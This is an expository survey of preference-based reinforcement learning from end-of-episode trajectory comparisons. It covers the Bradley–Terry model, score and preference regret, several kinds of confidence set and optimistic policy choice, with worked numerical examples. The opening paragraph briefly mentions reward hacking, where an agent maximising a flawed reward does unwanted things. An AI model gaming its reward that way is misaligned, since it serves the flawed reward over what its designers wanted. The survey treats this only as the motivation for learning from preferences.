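# Confidence sets and optimism for reinforcement learning from end-of-episode trajectory preferences

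## What is the learning problem, and how is success measured?

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour by learning which of two attempts at a task someone preferred. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Designers often struggle to write a good reward function, and an agent that maximises a bad one may do things nobody wanted, which is known as reward hacking. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two attempts. Researchers have applied preference feedback to robots, games, clinical trials and language models.

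In the strictest version of the problem, the agent makes two complete attempts, learns only which one the judge preferred, and starts again. It receives no numerical score and no feedback on individual steps. The theoretical questions are how many of these one-bit answers the agent needs before it behaves almost as well as possible, and how much performance it loses while learning. One family of algorithms keeps a confidence set, which is a set of reward models that fit the answers so far. These algorithms use the set optimistically, treating a policy as worth trying if it could be the best under some model in the set. Any guarantee for such an algorithm depends on a model of the environment, a model of the judge, and a definition of success, which is harder to settle than one might expect.

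### The protocol

The environment is an episodic Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect that probability. Each episode lasts H steps, called the horizon, and then the environment resets. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one episode, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H).

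A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) follow the textbook distinction between Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and step number, and history-dependent policies, which can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, set out the protocol that most later work shares. In each of T episodes:

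1. The learner picks two policies, π¹ and π², using all the trajectories and labels it has collected so far.
2. It runs each policy for H steps and records the trajectories τ¹ and τ².
3. It receives one bit, which is 1 if the judge prefers τ¹ and 0 if the judge prefers τ².

Each episode therefore contains two runs, so T episodes take 2TH steps in the environment. Only the evaluation is hidden from the learner. It sees every state and action, so it can estimate the environment's transition probabilities in the usual way, by counting.

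The absence of per-step rewards reflects how people actually judge tasks. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the example of a robot that folds a pile of clothes. Nobody knows what number a particular grip on a sleeve deserves, but anyone can check at the end whether the clothes are folded. (In their own setting the learner runs one policy and receives a verdict of success or failure, with no comparison.)

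*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) identifies two kinds of information that are lost when the learner receives only one bit per episode. The first is the size of the difference between the trajectories, since a narrow win and a large one produce the same label. The second is which steps mattered. With a horizon of 100, the label could be due to any of the 200 state-action pairs in the two trajectories. Working out which steps deserve the credit is the credit assignment problem, and the learner can solve it only by combining many labels on different pairs of trajectories.

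### A model of the judge

To combine labels, the learner needs an assumption about how they arise. The standard one gives each trajectory a hidden score s(τ) and makes the preference depend on the difference in scores:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model. Its link function, the logistic function σ, turns a score difference into a probability. The judge is more likely to err when the scores are close. It picks the higher-scoring trajectory about 95% of the time when the scores differ by 3 and about 73% when they differ by 1. When the scores are equal, it picks either trajectory with probability 1/2.

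Pacchiano and colleagues also assume that the score is linear in known features. A map φ turns each trajectory into a vector of d numbers, and s(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), w*⟩ for an unknown vector w*. Learning what the judge wants then means estimating the d entries of w* from yes-or-no data, which is logistic regression on the feature differences φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂).

Chatterji and colleagues describe a simple feature map with one coordinate for each combination of step, state and action, set to 1 if the trajectory passes through that combination and to 0 otherwise. With these features, w* is a table of per-step rewards with |S||A|H entries. The linear model doesn't require the features to add up over steps, so a coordinate could instead record whether the trajectory ever returned to its starting point, or how smooth the whole motion was.

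The learner knows bounds W and B such that ‖w*‖ ≤ W and ‖φ(τ)‖ ≤ B for every trajectory τ. Every score therefore lies between −BW and BW, and every score difference between −2BW and 2BW. The horizon H usually affects these ranges through B. If φ is a sum of per-step features with norm at most B′, B can be as large as B′H.

The last constant is κ, the largest value of 1/σ′(z) over all allowed score differences z. The slope σ′(z) measures how quickly the preference probability changes with the score difference. Where the curve is flat, quite different score differences produce nearly the same labels, so the learner can hardly tell them apart. The slope is never more than 1/4, so κ is at least 4, and κ grows exponentially with the range of scores. Pavlovic and colleagues, whose per-step rewards lie between 0 and 1, take the maximum over the interval from −H to H. Pacchiano and colleagues take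 it over feature vectors of norm at most B. This is a slip, because the link acts on differences of two feature vectors, which can have norm 2B. Using the wider range changes the value of κ but not the form of the bounds.

Adding 7 to the score of every trajectory leaves all score differences, and hence all preference probabilities, unchanged. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the reward as identifiable only up to an additive constant. The constant doesn't affect the ranking of policies, because it shifts all of them equally, but it complicates the use of standard methods such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action in absolute terms. Under the BTL model, the scale of the scores can be estimated from enough labels, because doubling every score would make the judge noticeably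 more consistent.

### When the best policy needs a memory

If the score is a sum of per-step rewards and the aim is a high expected score, the agent can ignore earlier states and actions. The reward it has already collected is fixed, and what it can still collect depends only on the current state and the number of steps left.

This argument fails if the trajectory's score is not a sum over steps. Suppose the agent starts in a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and both rooms lead to the same corridor, which has a red door and a blue door. The trajectory scores 1 if the agent picks the door that matches the room and 0 otherwise. The current state in the corridor is the same whichever room the agent came from, so every Markov policy scores 1/2 on average. A policy that remembers the room and picks the matching door always scores 1.

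Pacchiano and colleagues measure their learner against the best history-dependent policy, and the size of this policy class is one of the main technical difficulties. Even an environment with two states, two actions and five steps has 682 possible histories at which the agent must choose an action, so there are 2⁶⁸² deterministic history-dependent policies, compared with 1,024 deterministic Markov policies.

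Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid this by changing the problem. Their judge compares single state-action pairs, and the objective averages these comparisons over an infinitely long run. Under a standard regularity condition on the environment, they prove that some policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any policy with memory. The corridor is a counterexample to the same result for a judge who compares whole trajectories.

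### Two ways to count regret

Write s(π) for the expected score of the trajectories that a policy π produces, and π* for the policy with the highest expected score. Pacchiano and colleagues measure the learner by its score regret,

R_score = Σₜ [ s(π*) − ½(s(πₜ¹) + s(πₜ²)) ],

summed over the T episodes. If this total grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero and the learner is, in the long run, playing nearly optimal policies.

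Regret counts both of the policies the learner compares in each episode. If the learner compares the best policy with a much worse one, it incurs regret equal to half the gap in value between them, so repeatedly using a weak policy for comparison keeps adding regret. Regret is zero only when both policies are optimal, but comparing the best policy with itself gives no information about which policies are good. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes a related difficulty, which is that the learner incurs regret on every trajectory it runs but learns only from the difference between the two.

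Scores are hidden, so one might prefer a measure in terms of wins. Preference regret replaces each score gap with the margin by which the best policy's win probability exceeds one half:

R_pref = Σₜ ½[ P(π* ≻ πₜ¹) + P(π* ≻ πₜ²) − 1 ].

This needs a definition of what it means for one *policy* to beat another. Pacchiano and colleagues set P(π₁ ≻ π₂) = σ(s(π₁) − s(π₂)), the link applied to the difference in expected scores. Because σ is increasing, the policy with the highest expected score also has the highest win probability against any opponent. They go on to claim that for B and W at most 1 the two regrets agree up to constants:

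R_score / (2(e + 1)) ≤ R_pref ≤ R_score / 2.

The lower bound comes from writing the winning margin for a score gap x as (eˣ − 1)/(2(eˣ + 1)). The numerator is at least x, and for x below 1 the denominator is less than 2(e + 1). This proof is incomplete because B and W at most 1 allow gaps as large as 2, but a direct check shows that the inequality holds up to a gap of about 3.5.

Beyond that point the constant has to shrink as the score gap grows, because a win probability cannot exceed 1. Even the small simulation in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), with six states, three actions and four steps, has B = 4 and W = 1.5. Those bounds allow score gaps of up to 12, for which the constant in the lower bound drops from about 0.13 to about 0.04. It is still a constant for fixed B and W, so a learner whose regret is sublinear in one sense has sublinear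 regret in the other.

### Averaging over trajectories can reverse the ranking

The equivalence depends entirely on how Pacchiano and colleagues define a win between policies, and their definition does not describe what a judge would report. The judge sees trajectories, so if someone ran two policies many times and counted how often the first one won, the result would be the average of σ(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂)) over trajectories. Because σ is curved, this generally differs from σ applied to the average score difference.

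Suppose policy A always scores 0, and policy B scores 10 with probability 0.3 and −2 otherwise. B has the higher expected score, 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so under the definition in *Dueling RL* it beats A with probability σ(1.6), about 83%. But B wins only about 38% of comparisons between individual trajectories. It wins almost surely when it scores 10 and with probability σ(−2), about 12%, when it scores −2, which gives an overall rate of 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.12. The two measures disagree because the link function σ saturates. A lead of 10 gives B hardly more chance of winning than a lead of 5 would, while trailing by 2, which happens more often, is enough to make B likely to lose.

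*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with a judge who never errs. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while the other always earns 0.01. The first policy's average reward is ten times as high, but it wins only a tenth of the comparisons.

The right standard depends on what the score represents. If it measures a real quantity that adds up, such as money or patients cured, the mean is the natural target, and a learner with low score regret will rightly settle on B. If the score only describes a judge's choices, it is odd to deploy a policy that the judge would reject 62% of the time. Both standards are in use. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, keep the protocol of two policies and one bit, but they define a win by averaging over trajectories and measure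 regret as the sum of the best policy's winning margins. Shi and colleagues also average over trajectories, but one of their two trajectories always comes from a fixed reference policy, and they measure success by the probability of beating it.

With averaging, there may be no single policy that wins at least half the time against every other. Suppose a judge always prefers the higher score, and three policies have equally likely scores of 2, 4 or 9; 1, 6 or 8; and 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Xu and colleagues prove that such cycles can occur in a Markov decision process. Chen and colleagues assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. Randomising can produce such a policy. In this example, an agent that picks one of the three policies with equal probability breaks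 even against each. But Xu and colleagues warn that finding such a mixture usually means handling exponentially many policies.

Chatterji and colleagues observe that once the objective passes through the logistic function, the best policy may also depend on history, even with additive features, where a trajectory's score is a sum over its steps. Suppose the opponent always scores 0. The agent's first step gives it +3 or −3 with equal probability. On its second step, which starts from the same state either way, it can keep its score or take a fair gamble on another +3 or −3. Every policy here has an expected score of 0. If the agent always keeps its score or always gambles, it wins half the time. If it keeps its score when ahead and gambles when behind, it wins about 60% of the time, which requires remembering the result of the first step.

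This would not arise if the link were linear, because averaging before or after applying a linear function gives the same result. The earliest guarantees for the problem assumed a linear link.

### From dueling bandits to trajectories

The problem grew out of a simpler one without states. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) studies a learner that compares two of K options in each round. The motivating example is a search engine choosing among several ranking methods. Users do not rate results on an absolute scale, but when the engine interleaves two rankings on one page, their clicks show which one they prefer. The paper defines strong regret, which adds up the best option's winning margins over both chosen options, and weak regret, which counts only the margin over the better of the two. Preference regret is half of strong regret, with policies in place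 of options. The paper's best algorithm has expected regret of order (K/ε) log T, where ε is the best option's winning margin over the runner-up.

Applying this result directly, with every policy as a separate option, is impractical because the bound grows in proportion to K and even a five-step toy problem has 2⁶⁸² options. A usable method has to exploit the states, actions and features that policies share.

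Novoseller and colleagues proposed dueling posterior sampling in 2019. They score a trajectory by the sum of its per-step rewards, and the features count how often it visits each state-action pair. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over both the rewards and the environment's dynamics. In each episode it draws two samples from that distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and updates the distribution with the resulting label. The analysis replaces the logistic link with a linear one. Its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that regret per step approaches zero in the limit, but it gives no bound for a specific number of episodes. Xu and colleagues objected that the time needed to approach this limit could be exponential in the horizon.

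A year later, their own paper gave the first finite-time result. They measured success by sample complexity, the amount of data needed to output a policy within ε of the best, instead of regret. They counted environment steps and comparisons separately because human comparisons usually cost more. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each state, it runs a dueling-bandit procedure over the actions, following each action with the policy already fixed for the later steps. With a simulator that can start from any state and an additional regularity condition on the preferences, the algorithm needs on the order of H²|S||A|/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

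This requires two strong assumptions. The first is that the judge is willing to compare partial trajectories, from a given step to the end. The second, which policies A and B violate, is that whenever one policy has a higher expected reward than another, it wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in expected reward.

*Dueling RL* followed in 2021, and the conference version lists its authors in a different order, as Saha, Pacchiano and Lee (2023). The judge still compared only whole trajectories, but the paper replaced the linear link with the logistic one and allowed scores that are not sums over steps. It still proved regret bounds of order √T that hold for finite T. Its algorithm estimates w* from all the comparisons at once, rather than working state by state, and tracks how wrong that estimate could still be.

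## How is a confidence set built from comparisons of trajectories?

In the linear model, the learner estimates w* by logistic regression on feature differences. In episode ℓ, the feature difference is x_ℓ = φ(τ_ℓ¹) − φ(τ_ℓ²), and the judge's one-bit label o_ℓ equals 1 with probability σ(⟨x_ℓ, w*⟩). Before episode t, the learner's only data about the judge are the t − 1 pairs (x_ℓ, o_ℓ). The learner uses these pairs to build a confidence set, a region of parameter space that contains w* with probability at least 1 − δ.

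The same kind of list arises in the logistic bandit, a problem without states in which the learner picks a vector x in each round and receives a 1 with probability σ(⟨x, w*⟩) and a 0 otherwise. Most of the tools below come from work on this problem, which usually assumes vectors of norm at most 1. In trajectory comparisons, feature differences have norm at most 2B, so dividing the features by 2B satisfies this assumption, and multiplying w* by 2B keeps every score unchanged. The bound on the parameter's norm then becomes R = 2BW, the largest allowed score difference. In terms of R, κ = e^R + 2 + e^(−R).

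### From labels to an estimate

The log-likelihood of a candidate parameter w is the logarithm of the probability that w gives to the labels the learner received. With a regularisation term added, it is

L_t(w) = Σ_{ℓ<t} [ o_ℓ log σ(⟨x_ℓ, w⟩) + (1 − o_ℓ) log(1 − σ(⟨x_ℓ, w⟩)) ] − (λ/2)‖w‖².

The last term, with λ > 0, pulls the estimate towards zero. Without it, there may be no best estimate. For example, if the first trajectory wins all ten comparisons made in some direction, the likelihood keeps rising as w grows in that direction. The last term makes L_t strictly concave, and standard convex optimisation finds its unique maximiser, the maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ_t.

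At the maximum the gradient is zero, which gives

Σ σ(⟨x_ℓ, ŵ_t⟩) x_ℓ + λŵ_t = Σ o_ℓ x_ℓ.

Apart from the λ term, the fitted model predicts the same feature-weighted total of wins as the learner observed. Let g_t(w) stand for the left-hand side as a function of w. Subtracting its value at the true parameter leaves only noise and a small bias from the regularisation:

g_t(ŵ_t) − g_t(w*) = Σ ε_ℓ x_ℓ − λw*, where ε_ℓ = o_ℓ − σ(⟨x_ℓ, w*⟩).

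The learner knows that ‖w*‖ ≤ W, but ŵ_t may violate this bound. That is a problem because κ limits the flatness of the logistic curve only over the allowed score differences, and outside them the curve can be flatter still. Pacchiano and colleagues adopt a repair from Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*. They replace ŵ_t by a projection, the allowed parameter whose value of g_t comes closest to that of ŵ_t:

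w_t^L = argmin over ‖w‖ ≤ W of ‖g_t(w) − g_t(ŵ_t)‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

Here ‖v‖_M means √(vᵀMv), and V_t is a matrix defined below. This minimisation is not convex, so a solver may return a wrong answer. Faury and colleagues point out that the learner can skip it whenever ŵ_t already satisfies the norm bound. That condition is easy to check and, they say, usually holds in practice.

### The design-matrix ellipsoid

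The matrix V_t records the directions in which the learner has made comparisons:

V_t = κλI + Σ_{ℓ<t} x_ℓ x_ℓᵀ.

With it, Pacchiano and colleagues define their confidence set as an ellipsoid around the projected estimate,

C_t(δ) = { w : ‖w − w_t^L‖_{V_t} ≤ 2κβ_t(δ) }, with

β_t(δ) = √λ W + √( log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + 4B²t/(κλd)) ).

(Their formula has tB where this one has 4B²t. The derivation needs the squared norm of a feature difference, which can reach 4B².)

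The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the learner has compared often and wide in the others. For any vector u, ⟨u, w⟩ stays within 2κβ_t(δ)‖u‖_{V_t⁻¹} of its central value over the set. Suppose d = 2 and the learner has made 100 comparisons with x = (1, 0) and 4 with x = (0, 1). If κλ is small, the set is about five times as wide in the second coordinate as in the first, because √(100/4) = 5.

The radius follows from a short argument, which Faury and colleagues spell out.

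1. By the mean value theorem, g_t(w₁) − g_t(w₂) = G(w₁ − w₂), where G = Σ a_ℓ x_ℓ x_ℓᵀ + λI and a_ℓ is the average slope of σ between ⟨x_ℓ, w₁⟩ and ⟨x_ℓ, w₂⟩.
2. If w₁ and w₂ both satisfy the norm bound, every a_ℓ is at least 1/κ. Hence G is at least V_t/κ, in the sense that G − V_t/κ has no negative eigenvalues. The factor κ in the κλI term of V_t makes this work.
3. Applying this inequality once to G and once to its inverse gives ‖w_t^L − w*‖_{V_t} ≤ √κ ‖w_t^L − w*‖_G = √κ ‖g_t(w_t^L) − g_t(w*)‖_{G⁻¹} ≤ κ ‖g_t(w_t^L) − g_t(w*)‖_{V_t⁻¹}.
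4. The true parameter is itself a candidate in the projection, so g_t(w_t^L) lies at least as close to g_t(ŵ_t) as g_t(w*) does. By the triangle inequality, the last distance is at most 2‖g_t(ŵ_t) − g_t(w*)‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

The factor 2 therefore comes from the projection, and it disappears when ŵ_t satisfies the norm bound. The factor κ is the product of two factors of √κ, both from the inequality between G and V_t. The remaining step is to show that ‖g_t(ŵ_t) − g_t(w*)‖_{V_t⁻¹} is at most β_t(δ). The regularisation bias contributes the term √λ W, and the rest of β_t must bound the contribution of the accumulated noise Z_t = Σ ε_ℓ x_ℓ.

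### One guarantee for every episode

Textbook confidence intervals for logistic regression are unsuitable here because they assume that the sample size is fixed in advance and that the inputs are fixed. The learner uses its confidence set in every episode, and recomputing an ordinary 95% interval after each new label forever would be certain to produce some intervals that miss the true value. The learner also chooses each pair of policies after seeing the earlier labels. For instance, a learner that drops a policy after a few unlucky losses never collects the data that would correct its low estimate of that policy.

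One fact holds however the learner chooses. Given everything that happened before label ℓ, including the two trajectories on show, the noise ε_ℓ has mean zero. A sum with this property is a martingale, and the proof treats it like the winnings of a gambler. Fix a vector ξ and let the gambler's fortune after t − 1 labels be

F_t(ξ) = exp( ⟨ξ, Z_t⟩ − ⅛ Σ_{ℓ<t} ⟨ξ, x_ℓ⟩² ).

The fortune starts at 1. Each ε_ℓ takes one of two values exactly 1 apart, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the mean of exp(sε_ℓ) by exp(s²/8). The expected fortune therefore never rises from one label to the next, whatever x_ℓ the learner picked. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For example, with δ = 1/20, a gambler who starts with $1 and never gets favourable odds has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding $20. Because the bound covers the fortune after every label,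 the guarantee holds for all episodes at once.

If Z_t is large, F_t(ξ) is large for vectors ξ that point the same way, but nobody knows that direction in advance. The proof therefore averages the fortune over a Gaussian distribution of ξ. The average is again a fortune whose expectation never rises, and with a suitable variance it equals

√( det(κλI) / det V_t ) · exp( 2‖Z_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹} ).

With probability at least 1 − δ this stays below 1/δ in every episode, which rearranges to

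‖Z_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ ½ log(1/δ) + ¼ log( det V_t / (κλ)^d ) for all t.

The determinant of V_t is at most (κλ + 4B²t/d)^d, so the bound grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes. The formula for β_t has the same form with larger constants. Such inequalities are called self-normalised because the matrix used to measure the sum is built from the same random inputs as the sum. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári introduced this inequality to the study of linear bandits in 2011.

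### Weighting each comparison by its information

In V_t, a comparison between trajectories whose scores differ by 5 counts exactly as much as an equally long x whose two trajectories score the same. But the lopsided comparison reveals far less about w*, because the curve is flat there. A natural correction is to weight each comparison by the slope of the logistic curve at its score difference:

H_t(w) = Σ_{ℓ<t} σ′(⟨x_ℓ, w⟩) x_ℓ x_ℓᵀ + λI.

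This is the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how fast the fit gets worse as w moves.

The slope of the logistic function at score difference z, σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is also the variance of the label, so labels are almost free of noise where the curve is flat. The argument for the V_t ellipsoid combines two worst cases that cannot occur in the same comparison. It assumes the flattest part of the curve when it introduces κ, and then uses Hoeffding's lemma, which allows for as much noise as a fair coin flip.

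Faury and colleagues therefore prove a self-normalised inequality that uses the true variance of each label and measures the noise with H_t(w*) instead of V_t. In the units of the logistic bandit, the resulting confidence set contains every w with ‖w‖ ≤ R and

‖g_t(w) − g_t(ŵ_t)‖_{H_t(w)⁻¹} ≤ γ_t(δ), where

γ_t(δ) = √λ (R + ½) + (2/√λ) log( (2^d/δ)(1 + t/(4dλ))^(d/2) ).

For a run of T episodes, λ is set to d log T, which makes γ_t of order √(d log T) when R is fixed, with no factor of κ.

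This condition limits the distance between values of g_t. Limiting the distance between parameters requires a lower bound on the average slopes a_ℓ that doesn't rely on the worst slope, 1/κ. Such a bound exists because the logistic function is self-concordant, meaning that |σ″(z)| ≤ σ′(z), so its slope changes by at most a factor of e when z moves by 1. From z = 4 to z = 5, for example, the slope falls from 0.0177 to 0.0066, a factor of 2.66. Integrating the inequality shows that the average slope between z₁ and z₂ is at least σ′(z₁)/(1 + |z₁ − z₂|). Between 1 and 5, the average slope is 0.066. The lower bound from self-concordance is 0.039, while the bound from the worst slope is only 0.0066.

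When ŵ_t satisfies the norm bound, this gives ‖w − ŵ_t‖_{H_t(w)} ≤ (1 + 2R)γ_t(δ) for every w in the set. The factor 1 + 2R, which grows linearly with the range of scores, replaces one that grows exponentially. However, H_t(w) changes with w, so the set is neither an ellipsoid nor convex. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2021) note in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* that there is no standard way to optimise over it with a guarantee.

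### Keeping every parameter that fits almost as well

Abeille and colleagues enlarged the set to make it convex, by keeping every parameter whose log-likelihood is within some threshold of the maximum. This set is convex because the negative log-likelihood is a convex function, and the points where a convex function is below a threshold form a convex set. They derived their threshold from γ_t. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, found a smaller threshold by working with the likelihood directly.

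Let N_t(w) be the negative log-likelihood without the regularisation term, and let ŵ_t now be its minimiser among parameters that satisfy the norm bound, which makes a projection unnecessary. In bandit units, the set is

{ w : ‖w‖ ≤ R, N_t(w) − N_t(ŵ_t) ≤ r_t }, with r_t = log(1/δ) + d log( max(e, 2e·R·m_t/d) ).

Here m_t is the steepest slope of N_t over the allowed parameters. For the logistic model it is at most t − 1, since each label contributes at most 1.

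The proof is another gambling argument. For a fixed w, the ratio of the probabilities that w and w* give to the labels is exp(N_t(w*) − N_t(w)). If w* is the truth, the expected value of this ratio is 1 at all times, so by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This doesn't apply directly to ŵ_t, which depends on the labels. Lee and colleagues average the ratio over all allowed parameters, with equal weight on each. To show that the average is large whenever ŵ_t fits much better than w*, they look at a small copy of the allowed region, shrunk by a factor c towards ŵ_t. The copy takes up a fraction c^d of the volume, and within it the log-likelihood falls short of its maximum by at most 2R·m_t·c. Hence

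N_t(w*) − N_t(ŵ_t) ≤ log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 2R·m_t·c,

and choosing c = d/(2R·m_t), or 1 if that is smaller, gives r_t. The range R appears only inside a logarithm. The best earlier threshold for binary labels multiplied log(1/δ) by R.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply this result to trajectory comparisons, but they convert the set back into an ellipsoid based on V_t, now with λI in place of κλI. The conversion uses a second-order Taylor expansion around ŵ_t. The first-order term cannot be negative, because ŵ_t is the best allowed parameter, and each comparison contributes a curvature of at least 1/κ times the square of ⟨x_ℓ, w* − ŵ_t⟩. In the original units this gives

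‖w* − ŵ_t‖²_{V_t} ≤ 2κr_t + 4λW².

(The published lemma has κ instead of 2κ because its proof drops a factor of ½ from the Taylor expansion, but the order of the bound is the same.) The constant κ appears only once, in the bound on the squared distance, so the radius is of order √κ. The older argument worked with the gradient of the likelihood and had to convert both the parameters and the noise, which introduced a factor of √κ each time.

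Lee and colleagues also offer an ellipsoid based on the Hessian at the estimate, H_t(ŵ_t), with squared radius 2(1 + R)(4R²λ + r_t). It does not involve κ, and unlike the set of Faury and colleagues, it uses a single matrix for all w. Converting the likelihood-ratio set to an ellipsoid loses some tightness. In simulated logistic bandits with two features and 10,000 rounds, their optimistic algorithm had lower regret with the likelihood-ratio set than with this ellipsoid. However, one earlier method finished with a much tighter set than the ellipsoid version and still had much higher regret. Lee and colleagues suspect this is related to how the shape of the set interacts with the available options.

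### What an update costs

The V_t ellipsoid has the matrix that takes the least computation to update. Adding x_ℓx_ℓᵀ to V_t and updating its inverse takes on the order of d² operations, however many comparisons came before. The learner still has to refit ŵ_t. In linear regression a few running totals summarise all past data exactly, but the logistic function is nonlinear, so each step of the fit requires a pass over all t − 1 comparisons. If the estimate violates the norm bound, the learner must also compute the non-convex projection.

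The Hessian-weighted set is the most awkward to use. The learner must recompute H_t(w) for every candidate, so checking whether a single w belongs to the set takes time proportional to t. A membership check for the likelihood-ratio set also needs a pass over the data, but the set is convex, so standard solvers can find the largest value of ⟨u, w⟩ over it. That maximum has a closed formula for Lee and colleagues' ellipsoid, but the matrix H_t(ŵ_t) must be rebuilt whenever the estimate changes, which takes on the order of d²t operations. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues chose V_t for this reason, and they accept the factor √κ in the radius because it would appear in the regret bound anyway.

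*Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2022) avoids the repeated passes by replacing the sum of past losses with a quadratic function centred on the current estimate. The procedure adds the exact loss of the newest label and minimises the total to get the next estimate. It then adds the new comparison to a running matrix, weighted by the slope at that new estimate. Because it never revisits old comparisons, an update takes about d² log² t operations, and the matrix still reflects the local slope of the curve. The simplest version of the method first needs a warm-up phase, of length proportional to κ, to narrow down the parameter.

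These savings matter most when labels arrive quickly, as clicks on a website do. A person who has to watch two trajectories and choose between them takes far longer than a computer needs to go through 100,000 stored comparisons with a hundred features.

### Seventy-three wins out of a hundred

The differences between the sets are easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, each with feature difference x = 1, and the first trajectory wins 73 of them. The unregularised estimate solves σ(ŵ) = 0.73, so ŵ = ln(73/27), about 0.99.

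The negative log-likelihood is N(w) = 100 log(1 + e^w) − 73w, and its minimum is 58.33. For a sample size fixed in advance, an ordinary 95% interval contains every w for which N(w) is within 1.92 of the minimum, so it runs from 0.57 to 1.45.

The likelihood-ratio set must hold in all episodes and for any way of choosing the comparisons, so its threshold is higher. Suppose δ = 0.05, m_t is at most 100, and the learner assumes only that |w*| ≤ 5, so R = 5. The threshold is then log 20 + log(2e × 5 × 100), or 10.9, and the interval runs from just above 0 to 2.16. This is nearly two and a half times as wide as the ordinary interval and only just rules out an indifferent judge. Assuming |w*| ≤ 1 instead lowers the threshold to 9.3, which hardly changes what the labels themselves rule out. They would give an interval from 0.08 to 2.06, but the assumption cuts it off at 1.

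For the original V_t ellipsoid, by contrast, the constant κ is 5.1 for W = 1 and 150 for W = 5. With λ = 1, β_t is 4.0 for W = 1 and 7.0 for W = 5, so the radius 2κβ_t rises from 41 to about 2,100. Dividing by √V_t gives a half-width of 4.0 for W = 1 and 133 for W = 5. Both exceed the assumed bound, so the ellipsoid excludes nothing that the bound didn't already exclude. Reducing the half-width to 1 would take about 2,500 comparisons for W = 1 and about nine million for W = 5.

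The ellipsoid with radius of order √κ has half-width 0.99 for W = 1 and 5.8 for W = 5, again with λ = 1. The table gives the part of each set within the assumed bound. The Hessian-weighted set uses λ = log 100, following Faury and colleagues' recommendation, and the Hessian ellipsoid uses λ = 0.

| Confidence set after 73 wins in 100 | Assuming W = 1 | Assuming W = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| V_t ellipsoid, radius 2κβ_t | −1 to 1 | −5 to 5 |
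| V_t ellipsoid, radius of order √κ | 0.01 to 1 | −4.8 to 5 |
| Hessian-weighted set | −0.57 to 1 | −1.8 to 3.8 |
| Hessian ellipsoid around ŵ_t | −0.38 to 1 | −1.6 to 3.6 |
| Likelihood-ratio set | 0.08 to 1 | 0.00 to 2.16 |

The labels are the same in both columns. At the estimate, the negative log-likelihood has curvature 100 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 19.7. Both V_t ellipsoids use 100/κ instead, which is 19.7 for W = 1 but only 0.66 for W = 5. Using 0.66 amounts to assuming that all 100 comparisons had a score difference of 5, where the judge would almost never choose the second trajectory, even though the judge chose it 27 times.

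The example favors the likelihood-based sets because a win rate of 73% lies on a steep part of the curve. If the first trajectory had won all 100 comparisons, the likelihood-ratio set would run from 2.1 to 5 under the assumption W = 5, and from 2.1 to 10 under W = 10. Identical labels give a lower limit on the score difference but cannot distinguish a large difference from a very large one, so the upper end of the set comes entirely from the assumed W.

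## Which two policies should be compared next?

In an ordinary bandit problem, a confidence set and optimism are enough to choose what to try next. The learner scores each option by its highest value under any parameter in the set, then plays the option with the highest score. The learner loses nothing if that option is as good as its score, and otherwise finds out from the resulting data that it is worse.

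When feedback comes from comparisons, playing a policy may produce no data about it. Suppose there are two features and three policies, each of which always produces the same trajectory, with features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0, 0). The current estimate is ŵ = (0.5, 0.4), so the estimated scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0. The matrix is V = diag(100, 4), as in the earlier example with 100 comparisons along the first feature and 4 along the second. If the confidence ellipsoid has radius γ = 1, the score of a feature vector u is uncertain by γ‖u‖_{V⁻¹}. A could then score as much as 0.6 and B as much as 0.9, so the optimistic choice is B.

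If the learner runs B twice, the two trajectories are identical, so their feature difference is zero and the label is a fair coin flip. Neither ŵ nor V changes, so the learner selects B again in every later episode. If A really is better by 0.1, the learner loses 0.1 each time. In a random environment, two runs of one policy usually differ, but their expected feature difference is still zero, and the label carries information only about features that vary by chance under that policy.

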